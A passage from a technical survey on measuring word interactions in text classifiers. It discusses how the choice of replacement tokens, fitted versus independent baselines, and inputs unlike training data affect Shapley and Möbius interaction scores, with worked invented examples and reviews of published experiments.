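The choice of replacement is particularly important for Möbius coefficients, because a pair's coefficient is computed from four texts in which nearly everything is removed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) computes similar effects by masking words in a prompt and measuring the log-odds of the correct token. The replacements for the masked words can make up most of the text the model receives.

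### "Not" and "bad" with three replacements

The next table uses the two-word text "not bad". All three rows have the same output for the original text but different outputs when one or both words are replaced.

| Replacements for "not" and "bad" (invented example) | Both kept | "Not" kept | "Bad" kept | Neither kept | Mixed difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blanks | not bad: 1 | not: −1 | bad: −2 | empty: 0 | 4 |
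| "really", "good" | not bad: 1 | not good: −2 | really bad: −3 | really good: 3 | 9 |
| "so", "terrible" | not bad: 1 | not terrible: 1.2 | so bad: −3 | so terrible: −4 | −1.2 |

When a blank replaces each removed word, the score compares the word with its absence. Blanks are the natural choice for measuring what a pair of words contributes beyond the two words separately, if the classifier treats a blank as no evidence either way.

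Replacing words with their opposites compares "bad" with "good". Choosing "bad" instead of "good" lowers the output by 6 after "really" and raises it by 3 after "not", so the score is 9. This is the most direct measure of negation here, since a classifier that ignored "not" would score zero. The score is larger than 4 partly because "good" is further from "bad" than a blank is.

With "so" and "terrible" as the replacements, the score measures only how much the effect of "not" differs between "bad" and a stronger near-synonym. "So" is a word that often comes before such adjectives. Choosing "bad" instead of "terrible" raises the output by 1 after "so" and lowers it by 0.2 after "not", which gives a score of −1.2. The classifier handles the negation of both adjectives, since "not" raises the output by 4 before "bad" and by 5.2 before "terrible". The score is negative only because "not" has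 a bigger effect on the stronger word, but an analyst who saw only the score might conclude that the classifier had missed the negation.

Multiplication shows the same thing without any language. For f = c·x1·x2, the mixed difference between the actual inputs and replacements r1 and r2 is

c · (x1 − r1) · (x2 − r2)

With c = 1 and both inputs at 1, replacing both inputs with 0 gives a score of 1, replacing both with −1 gives 4, and replacing one with 2 and the other with 0 gives −1. The sign therefore shows the direction of an interaction only relative to the replacements. Oh notes a similar formula that uses average feature values as the replacements, and warns that a term with a negative coefficient can therefore have a positive interaction.

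Averaging over several replacements doesn't remove the score's dependence on which ones are chosen. If the reference texts are "really good" and "so terrible", the interaction of "not" and "bad" is (9 − 1.2)/2 = 3.9. This average is close to the score with blanks only by coincidence, and it hides that the two reference texts give scores with opposite signs. For an important pair, the altered texts are worth reading before their scores are averaged.

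### Grammars with known dependencies

Each of the three scores is correct for its own comparison, so the invented example can't show that one replacement is better than another. Jumelet and Zuidema built a setting where one can at least check whether the strongest interaction belongs to the right pair. They generated strings from artificial grammars, made corrupted versions with small changes, and trained networks to tell the two apart until accuracy was 100% on both training and test strings. They reason that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by using the grammar's actual dependencies. The results here are for an LSTM with 20 hidden units, and they report similar results for transformers.

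Average relative rank measures how well a method detects dependencies between symbols. If symbol i depends on symbol j, i's interactions with the other symbols are ranked from lowest to highest, and j's rank is rescaled so that 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The result is the average of this number over all the dependent pairs. Random scores give about 0.5. Only the order counts, so a method can get a perfect result even if the sizes of its scores are wrong.

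The simplest grammar is the identity rule. A string of up to 20 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet is well-formed if its first two symbols are the same.

| Average relative rank, identity rule | Zero vector | Well-formed reference strings | Corrupted reference strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
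| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Group ablation measures the joint effect by removal, as the drop in output after replacing both symbols. The plain Hessian, which needs no replacement, scored 0.93 on this grammar.

Archipelago goes from 0.24 to 1.00 on the same network when the reference string is corrupted instead of well-formed. This may be because ArchAttribute keeps a group of symbols and takes the rest from the reference string. A well-formed reference string already gets the highest output, so putting two identical symbols at its start can't raise it, and the correct pair scores zero. In a corrupted string, the same two symbols repair the error and raise the output to the maximum. The method can therefore detect a joint effect only if the symbols can change the reference string's output.

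The second grammar produces strings of nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". A corrupted string has one bracket changed. Each dependent pair is an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. One of the fixed replacements swaps round for square brackets but keeps their direction, so "(" becomes "[".

| Average relative rank, brackets | Zero vector | Swapped type | Well-formed references | Independent, one by one | Independent, together | Fitted |
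| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – | – |
| Shapley interaction | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – | – |

The Shapley interaction is barely better than chance at finding matching brackets when a removed bracket is replaced with a zero vector, but it is perfect when the bracket is swapped for one of another type. After any number of swaps, a string is well-formed exactly when both brackets in every matching pair have the same type. With all other brackets kept, the mixed difference for a matching pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, because swapping both leaves a correct string. For two brackets from different pairs, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The swap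 works so well because whoever chose it already knew the grammar, and Jumelet and Zuidema say it is unclear what the equivalent would be in natural language.

Group ablation's perfect score of 1.000 is odd. Swapping a matching pair of brackets doesn't lower the output at all, while swapping two unrelated brackets breaks the string. By the published formula, matching pairs should have the smallest scores and rank last. The result makes sense only if the ranking put small drops above large ones.

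Among replacements that do not rely on knowledge of the grammar, fitted ones came closest to the swap. They had no such advantage on a third grammar, palindromes, where the second half of a string mirrors the first. There the Shapley interaction scored 0.472 with a zero vector and 1.000 with well-formed reference strings, independent symbols drawn together, or fitted replacements. The plain Hessian, which uses no replacement, did well on the identity rule but fell to 0.413, worse than chance, on the slightly harder bracket grammar.

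### The same methods on RoBERTa

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. Nobody knows which interactions this model uses, so they used each sentence's dependency tree as a substitute. The tree links every word except the root to the word it depends on, and they checked whether linked words interacted strongly. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens so that they could compute the Shapley-based indices exactly.

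| Average relative rank, RoBERTa | Zero vector | Padding token | Independent, one by one | Independent, together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The zero vector did poorly on brackets and palindromes, but here it is the best choice for three of the four methods. Group ablation has the highest score in the table with padding tokens but falls to chance with random words, probably because two random words make almost any sentence unacceptable, whichever words they replace, so all the pairs have similar drops.

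A method can also score low because RoBERTa relies less on dependency trees than the test assumes, as Jumelet and Zuidema point out, so the results don't establish that zero vectors are right for RoBERTa. The ranks also get worse in longer sentences (for group ablation with padding, the correlation with length is −0.38), and they are only weakly related to whether RoBERTa classifies a sentence as acceptable (0.14). Jumelet and Zuidema left fitted replacements for RoBERTa to future work. The experiment does show that results on small artificial grammars are a poor guide to choosing a replacement for a large language model.

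### Whether replacements should fit the kept words

Researchers disagree about whether replacements should respect the dependence between features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that they should not. A model's inputs cause its output, however the things they represent are causally related, so the analyst should measure an input's effect by setting its value directly and letting the other inputs vary as they usually do. Conditioning on an observed value, by contrast, also brings in information about the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with replacements that depend on the remaining features and used independent ones only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the independent ones are correct.

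Their main example is the function f = x1, where x2 always equals x1 and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, choosing replacements that fit the known feature gives x2 a Shapley value of 1/4, even though f ignores x2, because the value of x1 can be filled in from x2.

In the same example, the choice of replacement also changes the mixed difference for the pair. With fitted replacements, the value function is 1/2 with neither feature present and 1 with either or both, so the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. With independent replacements, it is 1 − 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0, as it should be for a function of one variable.

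Fixed phrases have this problem in text. In the next invented example, "Hong" and "Kong" never occur separately in ordinary text, so a fitted replacement always restores the missing half. Three classifiers use different rules to decide whether a text is about Hong Kong:

| Classifier outputs 1 if the text has (invented example) | Interaction with blanks | Interaction with fitted words |
| --- | --- | --- |
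| "Hong" | 0 | −1 |
| "Hong" and "Kong" | 1 | −1 |
| "Hong" or "Kong" | −1 | −1 |

The three rules get different scores when removed words are replaced with blanks, but the same score when they are replaced with words fitted to the context. If each of two words determines the other, keeping one gives the same result as keeping both, because the fitted replacement restores the missing word. The mixed difference then becomes v(S) − v(S+i+j), which is the pair's joint effect with its sign reversed, so a phrase that strongly supports the prediction will have a strongly negative interaction. When the words depend on each other less, this distortion is weaker but doesn't vanish, since a word fitted to the gap before "bad" will sometimes be "not".

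Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend fitted replacements. They accept equal scores for models that agree on all realistic inputs, and they object to scores that depend on unrealistic ones. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The Shapley value for sex fell to zero in the copy with independent replacements, but was similar in both networks with fitted replacements. An auditor who used only independent replacements could miss a bias that still affected almost all predictions in the same way.

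Another experiment used generated data points with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value. In the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite of that value. A detector learned to find the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the largest Shapley values. With independent replacements, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Explanations that used fitted replacements failed far less often. Independent replacement combined features from different data points, which created new outliers, much as random words probably did in the acceptability task.

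Despite these good reasons for caution, fitted replacements are still unsuitable for finding interactions inside a model. Suppose several networks have perfect accuracy on the same set of bracket strings, and every fitted replacement produces a string from that set. Each network then outputs the correct label, so v(S) depends only on the strings. All the networks would get identical interaction scores, so even a perfect ranking of the pairs couldn't show how any of them works. Frye and colleagues show more generally that, for an ideal model, the fitted value function becomes the probability of the label given the kept features.

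Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between independent and fitted replacements depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average values. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacements, because its top features were ones the model used. For cancer data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to choose only some of a group of correlated genes. Fitted replacements recovered more of the 40 because correlated genes that the model had left out also received credit.

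Their linear examples also show what happens to pairs. Take f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, with every feature equal to 1 and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, and let x1 be independent of both. Given x2 = 1, the expected value of x3 is ρ, so with fitted replacements v is 2 + 3ρ for x2 alone, 3 + 2ρ for x3 alone and 5 for both. The mixed difference is

5 − (2 + 3ρ) − (3 + 2ρ) + 0 = −5ρ

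With fitted replacements and a correlation of 0.5, an additive model appears to have an interaction of −2.5. This can't happen with fixed, reference or independent replacements, because the analyst can use the same replacement text in all four runs. Each replacement text then gives a mixed difference of f itself, which is zero for an additive model. Fitted replacements depend on the kept words, so their distribution differs between the four runs, and that difference contributes to the score.

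A test of whether a classifier has learned negation should therefore use the same replacements in all four runs. These can still be plausible words, like "really" and "good" in the invented example. Fitted replacements help find words that carry the same information about the label in the data. A report that uses them should describe a negative score as redundancy, not as evidence that the model combines the words.

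*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses a different causal value function, which measures what would happen to an outcome in the world if someone set the features in S. It lets a change in one feature affect the others along a causal graph. If x1 influences the outcome only through x3, setting x1 makes no difference once x3 is set, so their interaction is x1's whole effect with the sign reversed. This interaction again reflects the relation between the features, not how a model combines them. The value function also requires a causal graph, which is hard to define for the words of a sentence.

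Fitted scores are difficult to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes their use as still debated and lists the need to estimate conditional distributions as a disadvantage. For text, the estimate usually comes from another language model, whose errors become part of the score.

### Comparisons from 2026

Two experiments from 2026 compare replacements directly, though neither uses text. Oh computed pairwise mixed differences for tabular models, drawing replacement values either from random rows of the data or from rows similar to the one being explained. In a synthetic test with correlated features, the scores identified the interacting pair more accurately with random rows. With similar rows, the correct pair ranked first 79% of the time for random forests and 84% for boosted trees.

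Oh uses the same row in all four runs, so these scores stay at zero for an additive model, unlike those in the linear example. The similar rows probably did worse because their values were too close to the original, as with "terrible" and "bad". A small change in the inputs leaves less of an interaction to detect, while errors in the fitted model remain.

On six real datasets, taking replacement values from similar rows instead of random ones also changed the ranking of single features. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.8 for medical insurance but only 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices, where features such as latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. Oh recommends reporting both versions in such cases.

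Heidari and Rabusseau tested whether the replacement affects how well their tensor network recovers exact scores for molecules. They replaced the features of removed atoms with the molecule's average, with zeros or with ones, and computed new exact scores each time. For single atoms, the cosine similarity between the network's scores and the exact scores was at least 0.976 with every replacement. For pairs, it was about 0.87 with averages or zeros but 0.72 with ones, which made the model's outputs vary about 30 times as much. Changing the replacement can therefore make an estimator much less accurate for pairs even if it works well for single features.

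## Reading interactions from a model never trained on partial text

A blank, a mask token or a random word in the middle of a review gives the classifier an input unlike the reviews it learned from. Sarpong and Commey list such inputs among the common ways in which attribution fails. For interactions, the argument against trusting the scores has four steps:

1. The mixed difference for a pair combines four outputs of the model.
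2. Usually only one of the four belongs to a natural text, the original.
3. Training constrains the outputs for natural texts and hardly constrains the others.
4. The score may therefore reflect behaviour that the training data never shaped.

Most scores give little weight to natural text. For a pair of words in a 30-word sentence, the only context that restores the complete sentence has a weight of 1/29 in the Shapley interaction and about one in 268 million in the Banzhaf interaction. Some partial texts are natural, though. Deleting "not" from "not very bad" leaves "very bad", which appears in any large collection of film reviews.

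Suppose someone retrains the invented classifier with a different random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Both copies output 0.6 for "not very bad" and −3 for "very bad". But the new copy outputs 0.5 instead of −1 for "not very" followed by a blank, and −1 instead of 0 for "very" between two blanks. Its mixed difference for "not" and "bad" is 0.6 − 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2.1, compared with 4.6 for the first copy, even though both copies give the same outputs for the two texts that a reviewer might write.

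Hase and colleagues reply that each copy does compute these outputs, so each score correctly describes its own copy. They were answering Hooker and others, who had pointed out that a drop in accuracy after removing words could come from the lost information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues argue that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the words changed its prediction. A model familiar with partial texts would be a different model with different training data.

 

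The scores of 4.6 and 2.1 each correctly predict what one copy of the classifier will do with a fragment such as "not very". But a score that changes this much with the seed is weak evidence about whether training taught the classifier to handle negation. An analyst who has the compute to retrain a classifier can check for this variation by comparing scores across several seeds.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of the alterations that define them and the model's training covered those alterations. By this definition, a removal-based score for a model never trained on partial text is unfaithful even if it perfectly predicts the model's output on every partial text. The definition settles the dispute only by stipulation, but it gives developers a condition they can train for.

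Recent work on language models still uses unfamiliar inputs. *DMDIntel* (2026) tests its attributions by replacing the top-ranked tokens with whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences in prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with end-of-sequence tokens. Large models are trained on many fragments and typing errors, so partial text may be more familiar to them than to a classifier fine-tuned on complete reviews, but a run of end-of-sequence tokens inside a prompt is still unusual.

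### How errors grow with the order

An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ of the classifier's outputs. The error in each output is the difference between it and what the classifier would have returned if it had been trained on partial text. If these errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in the interaction has standard deviation σ·√(2ᵏ).

| Order | Outputs combined | Independent errors, σ = 0.5 | Errors of 0.5 that all add up |
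| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.83 | 16 |

In the invented example, the Möbius coefficient of 4 for "not" and "bad" is four standard deviations from zero. The coefficient of −1 for "very" and "bad" is one standard deviation from zero, and the coefficient of 0.6 for all three words is less than half a standard deviation from zero. The calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty when one of the outputs is for the original text, since training did cover that text. A pair then has three uncertain outputs instead of four, and its standard deviation is 0.87 instead of 1.

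Real errors need not be independent, because one network produces all the outputs. If every blank shifts the output by the same amount c, the errors cancel in a pair's mixed difference (0 − c − c + 2c = 0), and the score is right. If the first blank shifts the output by c and further blanks add nothing, the errors sum to 0 − c − c + c = −c. With all other words kept, this adds the same spurious interaction to every pair in the text.

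A single bad output can also affect many scores. The output for the empty text is part of every Möbius coefficient, added for even orders and subtracted for odd ones. If the invented classifier returned 1 instead of 0 for three blanks, the coefficients for "not", "very" and "bad" would fall to −2, −1 and −3. The coefficients for all three pairs would rise by 1, and the coefficient for the whole phrase would fall from 0.6 to −0.4.

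Averaging over contexts helps against independent errors. In a ten-word text, the Banzhaf interaction for a pair uses all 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.06. For a set of five words in the same text, it is 0.5. Averaging does not remove errors that the contexts share, such as a general drift towards one label when half the text is missing.

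Oh compared scores for known functions with scores for models fitted to data from such functions. On the known functions, the method found the interactions exactly, with no false ones. On the fitted models, 86% to 91% of the top-ranked pairs were correct, and 91% to 95% were correct with dedicated interaction indices. The data were tabular, but exactly computed scores for a fitted text model would also include the model's errors.

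### Confident predictions from meaningless remnants

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) looked for partial texts on which networks behave absurdly. They repeatedly deleted one of the least important words while the prediction stayed the same, searching for the shortest remaining text. In one example, a network answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph. When they cut the question to "did", the network gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

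The remnants averaged 2.3 words for reading comprehension, 1.5 for judging whether one sentence implies another, and 2.3 for questions about images. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the network had classified correctly and gave the originals and the remnants to different groups of people.

| Human accuracy (%) | Original | Remnant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
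| Sentence pairs: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The shortened texts were constructed so that the networks made the same predictions on them as on the originals. When people had to choose between a shortened text and an equally short random selection of words, they picked each about equally often on most tasks.

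In one example, a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting a single word that had seemed unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. If the deleted word had no interactions in this context, its deletion would have left the effects of all the other words unchanged. An interaction score would therefore detect an interaction here, but it would describe how the network handles questions broken by missing words.

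These remnants came from a search for bad cases, so they don't show how often a random subset causes such behaviour. The networks are also old. And a prediction that looks baseless to a person may still come from the data. When Feng and colleagues gave 50 remnants per class from the sentence-pair task to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the original network 81.3% of the time, far above the one third expected by chance. Two networks with unrelated arbitrary behaviour would not agree so often.

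Image classifiers show the same ambiguity. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers made confident predictions even with 95% of an image masked and nothing recognisable left. But they also found that pixels from the borders of images were enough to train and test a classifier, so the remnants contained real statistical information even though they looked meaningless.

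### The "socially misaligned" explanation

Hase and colleagues accept that a score describes the trained model, but they call explanations of ordinary models "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. People expect a word's score to reflect how the model learned to treat that word as evidence, but on unfamiliar inputs the score also depends on the random seed and on settings the developer chose for other reasons.

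Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a mask token. Every explanation therefore uses the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that appeared in no training example. The example is extreme, since a long review with one masked word still contains plenty of familiar text. The most direct way to test how much the seed matters for such a review would be to compare explanations of it from models trained with different seeds.

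Hase and colleagues instead measured accuracy after random removals in the comparison of replacements described in the previous section. They trained ten copies of each model with different seeds on 10,000 examples per task. For most replacements, they drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and took the majority prediction.

They then trained the model on partial texts as well, a method they call Counterfactual Training. Each batch contains every text twice, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, under the same label. They tested this with BERT on the sentence-pair task, for every replacement except words proposed by a language model, which would have required too much computation. Accuracy on partial texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. The only significant difference they report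 is between attention masking and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed, at 2.2 points.

Accuracy on complete texts fell only slightly, by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on a dataset of medical evidence, and there was no loss on a fact-checking dataset.

The retrained models' predictions also changed less when words were removed. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search for the most damaging removals lowered the probability of the predicted label by 56 points in ordinary models and by 32 points in retrained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. They did not compute interaction scores, but changes of this size in single outputs could easily produce large mixed differences.

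### Main effects and interactions without a unique split

An ordinary network, even one trained on partial text, has no parameter for "not" together with "bad", so an analyst has to construct an interaction term. Even in a model with such terms, their values can be arbitrary. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that effects can move between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction.

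A model that takes two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1 can be written in more than one way. The formula x1·x2 has no main effects and an interaction of 1 when both features are on. The formula x1 + x2 − (x1 OR x2) has two main effects of 1 and an interaction of −1 whenever at least one feature is on. Both formulas always give the same output, but when both features are on, the interaction term is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

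The mixed difference is 1 with either formula, because it uses only the outputs. Any claim about how much of an output belongs to the interaction depends on the formula and needs a rule that fixes the split.

Lengerich and colleagues propose that an interaction should contain only variation that no smaller set of features can represent. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition, in which every interaction term averages to zero over each of its features. Their algorithm "purifies" a table of interaction values step by step. For x1·x2, with all four combinations equally likely:

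1. The row for x1 = 1 contains 0 and 1. Subtract its mean, 0.5, and add it to the main effect of x1.
2. The columns now have means of −0.25 and 0.25. Subtract these and add them to the main effect of x2.
3. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

The remaining interaction is 0.25 when the features are equal and −0.25 when they differ. For OR, these signs are reversed. AND and OR have the same main effects but different constants.

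The result depends on how often each combination occurs. Suppose the analyst keeps each word of the invented phrase independently with probability p. The purified interaction of "not" and "bad" in the full phrase is then (1 − p)² · (4 + 0.6p). Setting p = 0 gives the Möbius coefficient.

| Terms for "not very bad" (invented example) | Möbius (p = 0) | Purified, p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| constant | 0 | −0.675 |
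| not | −1 | 0.575 |
| very | 0 | −0.175 |
| bad | −2 | −0.175 |
| not + bad | 4 | 1.075 |
| very + bad | −1 | −0.175 |
| not + very | 0 | 0.075 |
| all three | 0.6 | 0.075 |

Both columns sum to 0.6, but the term for "not" changes sign. At p = 0.9, the interaction of "not" and "bad" shrinks to 0.045, although the classifier is the same.

Lengerich and colleagues think the true data distribution is the right one to use, but note that it is seldom known. It is hard to say what the true distribution of kept and removed words would be, because the removals happen only in the analysis.

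Their experiments with tabular data show that the choice matters in practice. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact. In models trained to imitate a risk score for criminal defendants, the distribution used affected the size and occasionally the sign of main effects.

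### Why transformers have trouble adding up words

An additive model has no interactions, so it would be a natural baseline for judging a network's interactions. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that transformers without position information cannot represent an additive model, however many layers they have, apart from trivial cases. An attention head averages vectors from the tokens, with weights that sum to 1. If a text consists only of the word "perfect" repeated, the average and the output are the same for any number of repetitions. An additive model would have to raise the output with each repetition.

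Real transformers receive position information and could in principle count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for all possible texts. To test this, they trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts of about 15 words, drawn from a vocabulary of ten. The log-odds of the labels were an exact sum of word weights. On texts that repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs were almost constant, while small fully connected networks followed the sum fairly well. However, random draws from ten words almost never produce a long text of one repeated word, so this test also used inputs unlike the training data.

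Averaging word values can create interactions that have nothing to do with language. Suppose a classifier averages the values of the words in a text, 2 for "good" and 0 for "film", and returns 0 for an empty text. With deletion, the outputs are 1 for "good film", 2 for "good", and 0 for both "film" and the empty text. The mixed difference is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, only because adding "film" to "good" lowers the average. If mask tokens with a value of 0 replace the removed words instead, the outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the mixed difference is 0.

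The proof relies on texts of different lengths. Masking keeps the length fixed, and at a fixed length an equally weighted average is a sum divided by a constant, so a transformer can be additive over the masked versions of one text. The theorem therefore gives more reason for caution about deletion than about masking.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What changes | What the score then describes |
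| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning with masked text | the classifier's weights | the retrained classifier |
| Separate surrogate | a second model produces the partial outputs | the surrogate, and the original only where the two agree |
| Built-in pair terms | the type of model | the new model, once a rule fixes the split |

A simple test of whether a model handles masked text is to mask every word, since the best it can then do is predict the most common label. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found that models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this. Training on a mixture of masked and complete texts solved the problem without lowering normal performance, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two reasoning tasks. Training only on masked texts reduced performance.

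Training on partial text also changes what an interaction means. A classifier trained this way ideally returns the probability of the label given the kept words. The mixed difference in log-odds for two words then compares how strongly the words are associated under each label. Suppose "not" occurs in 10% of both positive and negative texts, "bad" in 2% of positive and 10% of negative ones, and both words in 1% of positive and 0.5% of negative ones. The words occur together 5 times as often as independence would predict in positive texts and half as often in negative ones, so the interaction is log(5/0.5) = 2.3.

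This number reflects negation in the data. As with fitted replacements, every ideal classifier would get the same score, and words that imply each other, such as "Hong" and "Kong", would get a negative score. Retraining therefore makes scores less dependent on the seed and less informative about the particular network.

Developers must also choose a training target for partial texts. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to be as uncertain as possible on the remnants, whereas Hase and colleagues kept the original label. The uncertainty training left accuracy on complete inputs almost unchanged and lengthened the average reading-comprehension remnant from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Human accuracy on those remnants rose from 32% to 52%. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this benefit. If a developer trained for maximum uncertainty on every partial text and it worked perfectly,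 all partial log-odds would be zero. Every pair in "not very bad" would then have a mixed difference of 0.6 with the third word kept, so the scores would not show how the words combine.

Using a separate surrogate leaves the original classifier unchanged. Hase and colleagues object to one such approach, EVAL-X, because it evaluates explanations with a specially trained second model, which may not reflect how the original works. The objection holds even if the surrogate and the original agree on complete texts, since the two copies of the invented classifier also agree on complete texts.

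A surrogate fitted to the original model's outputs on partial texts, like the trees used to save model runs, avoids this objection but inherits the original's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Leemann and colleagues offer one such surrogate, SLALOM, which gives each token a value and an importance and outputs the average value weighted by importance. When up to ten random tokens were removed, its prediction error was up to 70% lower than the closest competitor's. But a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values. If "not" alone gives −1 and "bad" alone gives −2, SLALOM cannot give "not bad" a positive output, so it can represent one token diluting another's effect but not this kind of negation.

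Some models represent interactions with built-in pair terms. GA2M, one of the models that Lengerich and colleagues purified, fits main effects first and then adds a chosen number of pair terms. Some effects still ended up in the wrong terms, and purification changed them noticeably. The number of possible pairs is an obstacle for text, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million. A model limited to pairs also cannot represent the three-word interaction in "not very bad".

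*Noiser* (2025) avoids retraining by adding embedding noise small enough to leave the prediction unchanged. This keeps the inputs close to those the model was trained on, but it measures sensitivity near the original text rather than the effect of removing a word.

None of the three remedies in the table explains an existing classifier as it stands. If a developer deploys the retrained model or the model with pair terms, the scores explain the system that people use. If the original stays in use, the scores are evidence about it only to the extent that someone has compared the two models on the texts in question.

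For a few important pairs, an analyst can avoid partial text by choosing natural replacements, such as "really" for "not" and "good" for "bad". The original model's four outputs then come from ordinary text containing "not bad", "really bad", "not good" or "really good". This does not work for every subset of a 30-word sentence, because most combinations of replacement words would not read naturally.

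## What tests of interaction scores measure

Nobody knows the correct interaction scores for a trained text model, so researchers test the scores indirectly. They run a method on functions built with known interactions, use the scores to predict the model's output on altered texts, remove the words that the scores rank highest and measure how the output changes, or compare the scores with grammar or human annotation. A score can agree with the model without agreeing with people, and vice versa.

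### Functions with known interactions

Comparing estimates with exact scores, as Thies and colleagues did, can show that an algorithm calculates an index correctly, but not that the index is informative. For example, an algorithm that gives zero to every pair of words in a three-word XOR has calculated the pairwise Shapley interactions correctly, even though the words do interact.

Oh instead chose functions of eight features, such as x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, and checked whether a method ranked the interacting pair first. On models fitted to data from these functions, Oh's own method did slightly worse than dedicated interaction indices, mainly when a function had several interactions at once. In a harder version, with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features, the methods found between 61% and 84% of the pairs. A long review has hundreds of words and an unknown number of interactions, so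 a perfect result on eight features is little evidence of how well a method would work on one. The artificial grammars of Jumelet and Zuidema are closer to text, but they test only whether the right pair ranks high.

Even the correct pair and the correct score can leave open what the words do to each other. Here are two invented toxicity filters that output 1 for a comment they would flag:

| Words (invented example) | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Mixed difference |
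| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "idiot", "moron" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "kill", "process" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The interaction is −1 in both filters. In the first, either insult alone is enough to trigger the filter. In the second, "process" cancels the effect of "kill", as it should in a comment about software.

Oh's taxonomy separates such cases by comparing a feature's effect alone, its effect when all the other features are present, and the effect of the other features without it. A feature is inactive if it has no relevant effect either alone or in context, and standalone if the two effects are about the same. It is reversed if the context changes the direction of its effect, and amplified if the context makes the effect stronger. If the context weakens the effect, the feature is redundant when the other features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and gated when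 they don't. "Idiot" is therefore redundant and "kill" is gated. In "not very bad", "not" is reversed because it lowers the logit by 1 alone and raises it by 3.6 in context.

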